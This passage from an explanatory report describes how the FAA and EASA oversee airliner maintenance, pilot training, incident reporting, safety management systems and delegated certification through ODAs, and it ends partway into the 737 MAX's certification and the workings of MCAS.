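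If a mistake in maintenance work could endanger the aircraft, a qualified person other than the mechanic who did the work must inspect the result. The airline must also run what the regulations call a continuing analysis and surveillance system, to check that employees and contractors follow the maintenance program and that the program is effective.

After certifying an airline, the FAA assigns it principal inspectors for operations, maintenance and electronics. They and their colleagues review records, visit maintenance sites and observe training. Inspectors also ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights, and the captain must normally let them in. As with manufacturers, the FAA sends more inspectors to areas it considers riskier.

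### How the design determines pilot training

A pilot needs a type rating to command an airliner, which is a permanent endorsement for that type of aircraft. A panel of FAA specialists, the Flight Standardization Board, decides whether a new model needs its own type rating and how much training pilots need to fly it. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) explains the procedure to manufacturers.

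A manufacturer developing a new version of an existing aircraft first chooses an older version for comparison and lists the differences that could affect pilots. It then proposes one of five levels of training for each difference.

| Level | Minimum training | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or revised manual pages | A radio panel in a new position |
| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | A new audio system |
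| C | Practice on a device that reproduces a particular system | A different flight management computer |
| D | Practice on a device that reproduces flight maneuvers in real time | A speedbrake with new settings that changes how the aircraft flies |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator or the aircraft | Major differences in handling |

The board tests the proposal with pilots. To compare handling, pilots who are current on the older aircraft fly selected maneuvers in it and then in the new version, without any training on the latter. If they perform acceptably, the board can consider training at levels B to D. If they fail, the new version needs level E training and a separate type rating.

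Pilots who pass the handling test then take the manufacturer's proposed training course and a second test, though the board may combine the two tests. In the second test, pilots undergo a flight check and fly realistic routes with air traffic control, weather and possible equipment failures. The route flying matters because a short check might not reveal how pilots cope when several things happen at once. For an entirely new type, the board instead evaluates a complete type rating course.

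The board publishes its conclusions in a report, which FAA inspectors use when approving an airline's training program. A change to the aircraft can therefore alter the training at every US airline that flies it. An airline may train its pilots to a higher level than the report requires, but not to a lower one.

For example, a 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* for the Boeing 737 describes tests for the 737-10, the longest version, in May and June of that year. The eight pilots came from the United States, Canada and Ireland and had 2,600 to 35,000 hours of experience. The board found that level A training was enough for the aircraft's modified landing gear and for a new system that improves the measurement of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It did not evaluate the training a pilot would need to move from an aircraft with the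 new system to one without it. The draft keeps every version of the 737, including the 737-100 of the 1960s, under a single type rating.

Airlines save money if their pilots can fly a new model without simulator training, and a manufacturer can use this to sell aircraft. Yet the manufacturer also chooses the older aircraft for comparison, lists the differences and proposes the tests. It needs the FAA to accept these choices, and the FAA now stresses in its guidance that the comparison should account for changes accumulated over a design's lifetime. The board still depends heavily on the manufacturer to tell it about a system whose effects pilots might not notice in ordinary flying, as the 737 MAX showed.

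The result also depends on which pilots take part. An experienced test pilot may cope with a failure that would overwhelm a new first officer. For airliners with 30 or more passenger seats, the board must now include airline pilots of varying experience, some from foreign carriers expected to fly the aircraft. The FAA and regulators from Canada, Brazil and the EU had already used such a group to evaluate the modified 737 MAX. They concluded that pilots needed special training in a full flight simulator, according to the FAA (2020).

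### How problems in service reach the regulator

Airlines have reporting duties separate from those of manufacturers. Section 121.703 requires them to report listed mechanical problems to the FAA, such as fires, engine shutdowns and certain structural cracks. They must also report any other defect that they believe has endangered an aircraft or may do so. A report is due within 96 hours of the end of the 24-hour period in which the problem occurred. Airlines must also immediately notify the NTSB of an accident or any of several kinds of serious incident, including a flight control failure.

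Mandatory reports miss many mistakes that cause no damage. A pilot who misreads an altitude clearance but corrects the error in time may be the only person who knows why it happened, and may be afraid to admit it. The United States has several voluntary programs that encourage people to report such mistakes by limiting punishment.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. It removes identifying details from reports before sharing them. Someone who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if no crime or accident was involved and certain other conditions are met. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline's employees report safety problems to a committee that normally includes the company, the FAA and the employees' union. Many airlines also analyze recordings from routine flights, and the FAA restricts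 its use of those data for enforcement.

These programs can reveal new hazards, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how common a hazard is. A rise may mean that more is going wrong, or only that employees are more willing to report problems. Recorded flight data avoid this problem for events the sensors capture, such as an unstable approach, but they rarely show what the crew was thinking.

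The NTSB investigates accidents separately from the FAA. Congress placed the board within the Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it fully independent under a 1974 law. Congress reasoned that investigators may need to criticize a government agency and cannot do that properly if they depend on it. An agency that investigated the crash of an aircraft it had approved would have a reason to overlook its own mistakes.

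The NTSB relies on the companies involved for technical help. Engineers from the manufacturer and employees of the airline can join the investigation as "parties", as can the FAA. These people understand the aircraft, but they work for organizations with a stake in the outcome. The board limits this conflict of interest by writing the analysis and determining the probable cause itself.

The National Transportation Safety Board can make recommendations, but it cannot ground an aircraft or change a regulation. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days. The FAA may decline one, for example because it thinks the cost is too high for the expected benefit, but its reasons become public.

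### Safety management systems

One purpose of a safety management system is to ensure that someone acts on safety reports. FAA rules have required Part 121 airlines to have such a system since 2015. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and certain manufacturers.

A safety management system has four parts. The safety policy sets objectives and names an accountable executive who controls the company's money and staff, so that the person responsible for safety can pay for it. In safety risk management, employees identify hazards, judge their likelihood and severity, and choose controls. In safety assurance, the company uses audits, investigations and employee reports to check whether the controls work. Safety promotion is training and communication.

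Suppose an airline plans to serve an airport surrounded by mountains. In risk management, the airline might identify high terrain on the departure route as a hazard and require special pilot training. In safety assurance, it would then use flight data to check whether crews stay on the intended route. If many drift toward the mountains, the airline has to reconsider the training or change the procedure.

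The 2024 rule also requires a company that identifies a hazard in its operating environment to notify any organization that contributes to the safety of its products or services and that, to its knowledge, could address the problem. A company that receives such a notice must investigate. Companies must also give employees a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. A manufacturer that holds both the type and production certificates for the same product must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months.

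Several companies and trade groups objected to the duty to notify. GE Aerospace, which makes engines, pointed out that the company that finds a hazard may not know who can fix it. The Cargo Airline Association feared that employees might report less if their information was shared with other companies. In response to a related complaint, the FAA dropped a proposal that companies keep lists of all the organizations they deal with, because the lists could have run to thousands of names.

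AIN (2024) reported that the rule applied to 65 design or production certificate holders when it came out. Existing manufacturers had to submit a plan by November 28, 2024, and have until May 28, 2027 to put their systems into operation. The EU set an earlier deadline of March 7, 2025 for its design and manufacturing companies. The US rule does not cover companies that hold only approvals for replacement parts, certain standard equipment or modifications to existing designs. These companies can join a voluntary program, according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024).

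The evidence that safety management systems prevent accidents is suggestive but limited. The FAA looked at 215 accidents involving charter and commuter operators from 2015 to 2019 and judged that such a system could have helped in 35 that caused deaths or serious injuries. This is easier to judge in hindsight, when the hazard that mattered is known. The agency described its evidence from companies in the voluntary program as anecdotal. It estimated that the rule would cost $47.4 million a year and gave no figure for the benefits.

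There is still a good argument for the requirement, because employees of an airline or manufacturer usually notice a problem long before an inspector could, and the requirement obliges their managers to deal with it. How well this works depends on whether the managers want to hear bad news. A company can hold the required meetings and fill in risk assessments yet keep underestimating an inconvenient hazard.

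### A recurring sensor fault

A hypothetical airline has 60 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year. Several captains see their airspeed reading drop for a few seconds while the first officer's stays steady. Nobody yet knows that a supplier has changed a sealant and that moisture is getting into one batch of airspeed sensors.

After each flight, the captain must make sure the fault is in the maintenance log. Mechanics must then correct it or, if the minimum equipment list permits, defer the repair. They replace the sensor, and the aircraft returns to service. By the time a workshop tests the old sensor, it has dried out and works normally. Each case looks resolved, and the pattern will stay hidden if pilots decide that such a brief problem isn't worth recording.

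The airline's maintenance analysts are supposed to compare the cases. If these sensors normally fail once in 50,000 flight hours and the fleet flies 60,000 hours over four months, the airline should expect 1.2 failures. Six failures would give the analysts good reason to look for a common cause, because the probability of six or more would be only about 0.15% if failures were independent and still occurred at the normal rate.

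A smaller airline with five of the aircraft would fly only 5,000 hours in the same period. Even at the higher failure rate, it would average half a failure in that time, with about a 91% chance of seeing one or none. It could follow every procedure correctly and still be unable to detect the pattern. The manufacturer has a much better chance of detecting it because it may receive reports from dozens of airlines.

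A brief false reading on one instrument does not clearly fit any item on the FAA's list of reportable mechanical problems, but the larger airline must report it to the FAA if it believes the fault may endanger an aircraft. It must also notify the manufacturer under the 2024 hazard rule. A manager who regards the sensor problem as routine maintenance may not notify either of them.

The manufacturer's engineers can ask for the removed sensors and use production records to trace them to the suspect batch. They should also find out whether both sides of an aircraft could have sensors from that batch. The original safety analysis may have assumed that the two sensors would fail independently, which is not true if they share the same sealant.

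The events a manufacturer must report include the failure of more than one airspeed instrument on the same flight. Once the company determines that a defective part that has left its quality system could cause this, it has 24 hours to tell the FAA. The deadline doesn't start until then, so if its engineers keep blaming the airline's mechanics, or take months to agree on a cause, the FAA may hear nothing from the manufacturer in the meantime.

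The supplier may know about the sealant before anyone else. If it tells the manufacturer that the material changed, the investigation could take days instead of months. However, the 2024 rule leaves out some equipment makers, so the supplier may not need a safety management system. It still has to meet the manufacturer's requirements, and if it holds its own FAA approval for the sensor, it must itself report serious defects.

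The manufacturer can publish a service bulletin on how to find and replace the sensors. A bulletin is generally only advice, and an airline short of spare aircraft might postpone the work. The FAA can make the replacement compulsory through an airworthiness directive, but only if it recognizes the problem among the many reports it receives. The directive's deadline should also allow for the supply of good sensors. Other countries where aircraft of this type are registered have to decide whether to adopt the directive or take other action.

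The airline must then find every affected aircraft by serial number, replace the sensors before the deadline and record the work. It also needs to search its storerooms for defective spares, because a mechanic could otherwise install one on an aircraft the airline has already fixed.

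## How approval work is delegated to companies

Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows the FAA to delegate the examining, testing and inspecting that a certificate requires, and even the issuing of the certificate. The FAA can delegate this work to "a qualified private person" or an employee whom that person supervises. In aviation regulations a "person" can be a company, so the FAA can appoint either a single engineer or a manufacturer with thousands of employees. It mainly appointed individuals for most of the twentieth century, but since 2005 it has increasingly appointed the companies that employ them.

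### From individual designees to whole companies

In the 1940s, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, a predecessor of the FAA, set up programs to appoint engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners as designees, alongside the doctors who had examined pilots since 1927. The most important designees for aircraft design were the designated engineering representatives, who could approve technical data and find that designs complied with regulations. Many of them worked for the manufacturers whose designs they judged.

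The agency first delegated authority to companies in the 1950s, when the aircraft industry was growing too fast for the agency's staff to keep up. Makers of small airplanes, engines and propellers could then do much of their own certification work. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) lists the programs that followed, each with its own rules. In the 1960s, some repair stations, airlines and manufacturers gained the power to approve modifications. Delegation was extended to major repairs in 1978, and in the 1980s the FAA let organizations issue airworthiness certificates.

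The number of individual designees grew much faster than the FAA's own staff, according to figures from the GAO, the congressional audit agency, cited in *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009). Between 1980 and 1992, the number of engineering designees under the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330%, while the number of FAA certification staff rose by 31%. The ratio rose from about 3 designees per staff member to 11, and was over 30 in some of the sections that handled the most complex systems. By 1993, the GAO estimated that designees were doing 90 to 95% of the certification work.

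The 2005 rule replaced the separate company programs with a single one, the ODA. It also expanded the functions a company could perform and let organizations without an FAA certificate, such as groups of consulting engineers, apply. Companies could apply from November 2006, and the old programs were to end three years later. Boeing received its ODA in 2009.

### What a company needs to obtain an ODA

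An applicant needs suitable staff and facilities, and experience with both the work and FAA procedures. The FAA looks at the organization's experience, not just its employees' experience. In 2005, a composites company asked the FAA to accept new firms with veteran engineers. The FAA refused because the engineers also needed a record of working with one another and with the agency.

The FAA can refuse an ODA even to a fully qualified company, whereas it must issue a type certificate if the design passes. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2016), the instructions in force when the agency certified the 737 MAX, allowed a new ODA only if the company had enough certification work to justify it, the FAA would benefit, and the agency had the staff to manage it.

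The 2016 instructions described eight types of ODA. A company with a type certification ODA could run most of a certification project and issue airworthiness certificates, but the FAA still issued the type certificate and any amendment to it. With a production ODA, a manufacturer could issue airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it built. The holder of an ODA for modifications could issue the supplemental type certificate itself.

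The people in the company who perform these functions are the members of its ODA unit, which an ODA administrator manages. Before the FAA can authorize the unit, it must approve a procedures manual that lists the functions the unit may perform, the products it may work on, the qualifications for each position, and the company's methods for training and auditing unit members. The FAA must approve most later changes to the manual in advance. Under the 2016 instructions, FAA staff could not use side agreements to add to the manual or get around it.

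A senior executive, usually the chief executive, also had to sign a memorandum promising that the company would use the same care and judgment as the FAA. If that executive's successor refused to sign, the FAA had to end the ODA.

### How a unit member makes a finding

Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace the mechanical latches on an airliner's cargo door with electrically driven ones. It sends the FAA a notification letter describing the project and recommending which findings, if any, the agency should make itself. The FAA team that supervises the company then decides which findings to delegate, and may delegate all of them. It might instead keep the findings on the latches' software, which is new to the company, and delegate those on the strength of the metal parts.

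The company's designers calculate the loads on the latch and plan a test. An inspector from the ODA unit checks that the test latch matches the drawings. An engineer from the unit reviews the plan and the results, decides whether they satisfy the regulation, and signs an FAA form. That signature has the same effect as an FAA engineer's. The FAA must make the findings it kept for itself before the unit can issue any approval that depends on the software.

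The engineer who signs may spend the rest of the week on ordinary company work. Only the unit's lead administrator has to be a full-time employee. But while performing a delegated function, the engineer is legally a representative of the FAA's Administrator and must follow the agency's policies, even if the company would prefer a different answer.

The company recommends what the FAA should look at, so the agency's choice depends partly on how well the letter describes the change. If the letter presents the new latches as a simple replacement, an FAA engineer with many other projects may see no reason to ask about the software. Congress has since limited this discretion for airliners. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about human behavior before delegating findings related to a feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, unless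 the work is routine.

The company's duties continue after approval. Under the 2016 instructions, it had to tell the FAA within 24 hours of identifying a potentially unsafe condition in something its unit had approved, and within 72 hours of identifying most other errors. If the FAA required an investigation, the company had to establish whether the problem was isolated and whether a qualified person had made the original finding.

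### Who chooses and manages the unit members

Individual designees often worked for manufacturers too, but the FAA appointed each of them by name and dealt with them directly. *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, a post by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, describes designees who had worked with the same FAA engineers for years and earned their trust. An FAA engineer could learn which designees were careful and which tended to accept weak evidence, and designees knew whom to call when they had doubts about a design.

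Under an ODA, the company appoints the unit members. Under the 2016 instructions, the company first gave the FAA a candidate's name so the agency could search its records for evidence of carelessness or dishonesty. The company then assessed the candidate's qualifications. FAA staff reviewed the company's choices for at least the first two years. After that, they expected to leave the decisions to the company unless it had chosen badly or had appointed too few people for them to judge its choices.

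In comments on the 2005 rule, Boeing, the small-aircraft maker Piper and others argued that reviewing individual members contradicted the idea of supervising the organization as a whole. The FAA agreed with that aim but insisted on reviewing a company's choices of members until the company had shown it could choose well.

Unit members also now usually deal with the FAA through the company's ODA administrator, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*. This saves the FAA from having hundreds of separate conversations with one company and keeps the company's position consistent. However, the administrator may resolve a disagreement before anyone at the FAA learns of it.

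The regulations are meant to protect unit members from their employer. eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) requires the company to give them enough authority to do the work and to keep their other duties and any "other interference" from affecting it. The unit's administrator must report to a manager senior enough to resist pressure from the rest of the company. These rules give a unit member grounds for complaint, but the company still decides the member's salary, promotion and next assignment.

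A manager can also influence an engineer in the unit without giving an improper order. If a test has run late and the first delivery is a month away, a manager may break no rule by asking every morning whether the approval is ready, but the engineer may then accept an analysis in place of a second test that would have been worth doing. An FAA employee would also face some pressure, because manufacturers complain to the agency and to Congress about delays, but that employee's career would not depend on the manufacturer.

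After the MAX crashes, Congress and the FAA restored some of the direct contact between the agency and unit members. Under a draft that the FAA (2024) released for comment, the agency would approve the unit members chosen by type certification ODA holders and assign FAA advisors to them. A separate notice, which the FAA (2024) extended that year, set out how the agency would handle reports of interference and keep unit members free to contact it.

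The number of individual designees is likely to fall because the FAA expects companies with ODAs to use their ODA units instead where they can. The agency's reason is that managing organizations is "more efficient" than managing many individuals, as quoted in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) from NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses.

### How the FAA supervises an ODA

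The company must audit its own unit. Under the 2016 instructions, it had to do so at least once a year, review samples of each member's work for accuracy, and send the results to the FAA. The FAA team read these audits and examined completed projects. At least one of the team's engineers had to make a supervisory visit to the company each year, but the team could do most of its engineering supervision by reading documents. Staff who supervised manufacturing had to observe some inspections in person.

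The team had to examine enough work to judge whether the organization was performing well, but it did not have to assess every unit member. How much it could examine depended on its size. According to an international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX's certification in 2019, the FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 employees around the time of the MAX crashes, and Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 unit members, or about 33 for each FAA employee.

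If all 45 employees had spent a 1,700-hour working year only on supervision, they would have had 51 hours for each unit member, or about an hour a week. But the office also had to work on the findings the FAA had kept for itself. The ratio is only a rough guide to the quality of supervision, since many unit members did delegated work for only part of their time, and an experienced engineer can learn a lot from a small sample. Still, FAA staff had little time to get to know most of the people acting on the agency's behalf.

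FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), known as Revision C, replaced the 2016 approach. The agency now plans its checks according to risk and spreads them over one to four years, instead of relying on a periodic inspection and a yearly supervision record. FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that the length of this period depends on the company's performance and the complexity of its authorization. The FAA sets a minimum number of checks for each delegated function by combining the severity of a possible mistake with its likelihood, which it estimates from the company's unfinished corrective actions.

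This should direct attention to companies with known weaknesses, but it works less well for weaknesses that nobody has found. A company that looks hard for problems in its own unit may have a longer list of corrective actions than a complacent one, and so appear less safe. The FAA also considers the company's culture and its system for making improvements, which are harder to measure but may help it distinguish a diligent company from a complacent one.

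#### Suspending or ending an ODA

The FAA can suspend or end an ODA, like any other delegation, without a particular reason. The company cannot appeal to the NTSB, as an airline could if the FAA suspended or revoked its certificate, because an ODA is not a certificate. On paper, the FAA has more power over an ODA than over almost any other approval it grants.

Suspending a large manufacturer's ODA would return a lot of work to the FAA. An office of 45 could not make all the findings that 1,500 unit members make, so aircraft would wait for approval while airlines and suppliers lost money. The agency can more easily withdraw a single function, remove a particular unit member or keep more findings for itself. These lesser measures are credible because the FAA has enough people to carry them out.

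### Why the FAA delegates, and what critics object to

The simplest reason to delegate is staffing. In the 2005 rule, the FAA cited an estimate by congressional auditors that its certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years. It argued that delegating routine work would let its own engineers concentrate on the work most important to safety. Companies also benefit because they don't have to wait for an FAA engineer. The agency acknowledged that some applicants might pay more for an approval from an ODA than from the FAA, but thought the time saved could be worth the extra cost.

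Delegation also gives the FAA access to people who know the product. An engineer who has worked on hydraulic systems for 20 years may notice a weak assumption that a government generalist would miss. Downer cites a 1989 case in which the FAA delegated nearly all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, the computer that helps the crew plan and follow the route. The FAA's own staff did not understand the system well enough to help set the test requirements or check that it met the rules.

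The FAA recognizes that private delegates do not always know more. In 2005, it dropped a plan to delegate approvals for parachute operations after the United States Parachute Association objected. The agency agreed that bringing in less experienced outsiders could harm the activity's good safety record.

Of the 36 parties that commented on the 2005 rule, 14 opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions with members at the FAA. Several pointed to past failures by designees and said the agency should hire more inspectors instead. The FAA replied that the failures were few compared with the work designees did, and that the new program did not use money that could otherwise go to inspectors. The claim about money was probably true of the program's own budget, but the more work an agency can pass to companies, the easier it is for Congress to leave the agency's staff at the same size.

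Another commenter warned that supervising systems instead of individual technical decisions would weaken the FAA's technical oversight. The agency disagreed and said the time it saved would increase safety. The commenter had a point, because engineers keep their skills by using them. If FAA staff mainly review manuals and audit reports, they may gradually lose the ability to judge whether a unit member's technical decision was right. The agency would then have to delegate more, which would give its staff less practice.

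Downer cites some evidence of such a decline. In 2004, congressional auditors reviewed the training records of 90 FAA certification engineers and found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported their certification work. Many had taken courses in management and leadership instead. The FAA had also set up a program for senior specialists to advise on difficult subjects. It identified 23 fields that needed a specialist, but at one stage had filled only eight positions.

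Defenders of delegation reply to concerns about divided loyalty by pointing out that crashes are bad for business, which gives a manufacturer good reason to want honest findings from its engineers. Downer's example is the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. After several accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, some airlines advertised that they didn't fly it, others canceled options to buy it, and its successor sold poorly.

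That incentive is strongest when a company knows a design is dangerous, and weaker when the danger is uncertain and the cost of delay is obvious. A manufacturer may lose a large order next month if it postpones certification, whereas a doubtful assumption may never cause an accident, or may cause one years after the responsible managers have left. Downer himself notes that certification would be unnecessary if self-interest were enough to make aircraft safe.

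### Downer's argument that regulators judge people

Downer argues that staffing is only part of the explanation, and that regulators with unlimited money would still have to rely on manufacturers' engineers. His journal article *Trust and technology* (2010) also makes this case. The argument starts from the observation that even simple safety tests require judgments that no rulebook can settle.

One of his examples is the test of whether an engine can withstand a bird strike. Engineers run the engine at high speed and fire a dead bird into it from a cannon. The FAA set the bird's speed at 200 knots, roughly that of an airliner taking off or landing. Critics proposed 250 knots, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that the faster test would be easier to pass, because the size of the piece each fan blade cuts from the bird and the angle of impact stress the blade most at about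 200 knots. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, doubted this.

To decide who is right, someone has to understand how that particular blade bends and breaks. Much of this knowledge comes from years of designing and testing blades, and engineers cannot write all of it down. An outsider can confirm that the bird had the right weight and speed, but may be unable to tell whether the test was demanding. The same difficulty arises in thousands of other decisions about an airliner.

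Downer concludes that the FAA replaces a technical problem it cannot solve with a more manageable social one, which is deciding whether the engineers making the technical judgments are competent and honest. FAA staff can do this without being able to design an engine, but they need to know enough to follow the engineers' discussions and to learn whom other engineers respect and which projects worry them. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. He quotes a 1998 recommendation from the National Research Council, a body that advises the US government, that the FAA should put its engineering effort into assessing design teams instead of looking for faults in specific designs.

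This account explains why the FAA asks about a designee's integrity as well as qualifications, and why it values a long working relationship. It also reveals a weakness in the ODA system, which Downer did not discuss because he was writing about individual designees. The FAA can judge engineers by reputation only if its staff spend time with them. When a company chooses its own unit members and an administrator speaks for them, the FAA mostly gets to know the administrator and must trust the company's opinion of its engineers.

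Downer probably overstates how little a regulator can judge for itself. By his own figures, delegation varied a good deal between FAA offices. In 1989, the branches for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of test plans, while those for aircraft structures, where technology changed more slowly, delegated the least. If regulators were always unable to make technical judgments, these differences should have been smaller. The figures suggest that much of the problem came from new technology for which the FAA had not yet hired or trained enough people.

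An outsider can also find mistakes without knowing as much as the designer. An FAA engineer does not need to know how to build a sensor to ask what happens if it gives a false reading. Designers who have worked together for years may all have stopped asking such questions. Good reputations offer little protection against a mistake the whole team shares, because its members will sincerely vouch for one another's work.

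Downer's view is more persuasive as a warning about what certification means. The FAA presents its approval as the result of objective rules, but it depends heavily on trust in particular people. He argues that this presentation discourages public debate about whether manufacturers' interests match those of passengers, which people can discuss without engineering training. He also thinks the pretense has an advantage, because it lets experts settle difficult trade-offs away from sensational news coverage.

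### Design organisation approval in Europe

When EASA certifies a new airliner, the manufacturer must hold a design organisation approval, and it declares in its own name that the design complies. Nobody at the manufacturer acts on EASA's behalf. EASA decides how much of the evidence for compliance to check.

To obtain the approval, a company must have a system for controlling its design work and checking its own evidence of compliance. Each test report or analysis is reviewed and signed by a compliance verification engineer who did not prepare it. Other staff monitor whether everyone follows the procedures. When the project is complete, the company makes its declaration. EASA can then issue the type certificate if its own checks have found no failure to comply and no unsafe feature.

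The American legal test calls for an official finding on each requirement, whereas EASA must verify a selection of the company's work and find nothing wrong with it. The European test reflects more openly what a regulator with limited staff can do, but it means that for some requirements no one outside the company has examined the evidence.

EASA calls the amount of checking it does its "level of involvement". Under EU rules adopted in 2019, it divides a project into groups of related work and assesses how likely the company is to have missed a failure to comply in each group, and how much harm that could do. These assessments depend on whether the design is new or complex, how critical it is to safety, and how well the company has performed in that field. Under its guidance, EASA sorts the groups into four risk classes.

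The metal parts of the cargo door latch, from an experienced company using familiar methods, might be in the lowest class. EASA would agree to the plan and leave the work to the company. The software of an entirely new flight control system, from a company that had never developed one, would be in the highest class. EASA's engineers would read much of the evidence and attend many of the tests.

As in the United States, the company proposes how closely the regulator should review each part of the project. It has a commercial reason to describe a feature as familiar, and may honestly believe it is. Both agencies therefore need engineers who can recognize from a short description that a change is more important than it sounds.

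An approved European company can also approve minor design changes and repairs without EASA, and some major ones if EASA has given it that privilege. It makes these decisions under its own approval, whereas an American unit member signs on behalf of the FAA. Congress once provided for design organization certificates that would have worked similarly to the European approvals. In 2003, it gave the FAA four years to produce a plan for them, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

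The two systems differ less in practice than in law. The 2016 FAA instructions allowed some design approvals to rest on the company's showing of compliance, without an individual unit member separately approving the data. In Europe, the compliance verification engineer does much the same work as a unit member, and often has the same kind of training and the same worries about deadlines.

| Arrangement | Who decides that the evidence is sufficient | What the regulator mainly has to trust |
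|---|---|---|
| Individual designee | A person the FAA has appointed, often a manufacturer's employee | That person's competence and honesty, which FAA staff can judge from direct contact |
| ODA | A unit member acting for the FAA, or the FAA if it keeps the finding | The company's choice of unit members and its willingness to leave them alone |
| European design organisation approval | The company, with EASA checking selected work | The company's internal checks, and EASA's own judgment of which work is risky |

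Supporters of the European system can argue that it makes responsibility clearer. The public knows that the manufacturer has vouched for its own aircraft and that EASA has checked part of the work. Under an ODA, a company employee's signature counts as the government's, which may make the review seem more independent than it was.

An engineer who disagrees with management has an advantage under the ODA. A unit member has a legal duty to the FAA, and a manager who interferes puts the company's authorization at risk. A compliance verification engineer is also supposed to be independent, but acts only as an employee. How much the American engineer's legal status helps depends on whether the FAA hears about the interference and acts on it.

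### Is either system safer?

Accident records do not yet show whether the American or the European system is safer. Boeing's annual statistics put the fatal accident rates of the Airbus A320 family and of the 737 generation before the MAX at roughly one per 10 million flights each, but regulators approved both designs before either the ODA or EASA existed. The FAA and EASA also review aircraft that the other has certified, so an airliner that flies worldwide has usually been through some version of both systems. EASA had accepted the 737 MAX's American type certificate, for example.

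Design faults also cause too few accidents for a useful comparison. Downer cites a count of major accidents from 1982 to 1991 in which investigators attributed 12.5% of those with a known cause to the aircraft's design or systems. Suppose two fleets each make 100 million flights, with about 10 fatal accidents, and that the same share applies. The first fleet would average 1.25 accidents caused by design. If a worse approval system doubled that number for the second fleet, its average would be 2.5. By chance alone, the first fleet would still have at least as many design accidents as the second about 35% of the time.

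In 2005 the FAA said, based on its experience with the earlier programs, that approvals by delegated companies were as good as its own. One commenter accepted that this might be true of aircraft certification but not of pilot examiners, whose mistakes had sometimes forced the FAA to retest pilots. The FAA conceded that some programs had had problems but did not accept that designees' work was worse overall.

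A better test would be to have independent specialists recheck the evidence for a random sample of past findings by FAA engineers, individual designees, unit members and European companies, without knowing who had approved it. The share of mistakes in each group would be more informative than decades of accident statistics. The specialists would need confidential design data, and they might miss an error that everyone in the field was making. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published such a comparison.

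## How the 737 MAX was certified

In 2010, Airbus began selling the A320neo, a version of the A320 with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing responded the next year by putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new airliner. The changed product rule allowed Boeing to seek approval for the 737 MAX under the type certificate that the FAA had issued for the first 737 in 1967. The MAX is the 12th derivative of that aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

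Boeing applied for the MAX's amended type certificate in January 2012, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the first crash. The new engines received their own approval late, so Boeing had its official application date moved to June 30, 2012, to stay within the five-year limit on applications. The standards the MAX had to meet stayed the same. The FAA finished its flight tests in February 2017 and issued the certificate on March 8.

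### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737's wings are close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher than the old ones. At a high angle of attack, the housings around these engines produce lift ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, which tends to raise the nose further.

Under US standards, the control column must not become easier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, because the pilot could then raise the nose too far. In a stall, the wing loses much of its lift because its angle of attack is too high. Boeing's tests and analysis indicated that the MAX would probably have trouble meeting the standards for control forces. The company made some aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS was meant to give the controls the right feel, although news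 reports often called it an anti-stall system.

MCAS also helped keep pilot training cheap. According to KNKT, Boeing needed the system to make the MAX handle enough like the previous generation of 737s that pilots would not need simulator training.

### How MCAS moved the stabilizer

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail. Pilots push or pull the control column to move the elevators, which are hinged panels at the stabilizer's rear edge. To avoid holding the column in position for long periods, they trim the aircraft by using switches on the control wheel to tilt the whole stabilizer. If the stabilizer tilts too far, the elevators can't overcome its effect.

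MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack appeared to be high. It then tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose. A small vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, and each vane sent its readings to a separate flight control computer. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it used only the vane on its own side. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, even if the other vane was working.

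A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, but this also reset it. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that feature while MCAS was operating. Pilots could still disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor with a pair of cutout switches, but they then had to trim the aircraft with a hand wheel.

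According to KNKT, the pilots could have kept the aircraft controllable by no longer using the trim switches, so that MCAS did not reset, by holding those switches long enough to fully reverse each MCAS movement, or by using the cutout switches. Short trim inputs were dangerous because they reset MCAS without fully reversing its last movement. Suppose MCAS tilted the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees. After four rounds, the stabilizer would have moved a net 4 degrees, close to its nose-down limit of 4.2 degrees.

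### The hazard rating and the three-second assumption

In late 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. At that stage, MCAS could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. During certification, Boeing rated a mistaken activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme maneuvers.

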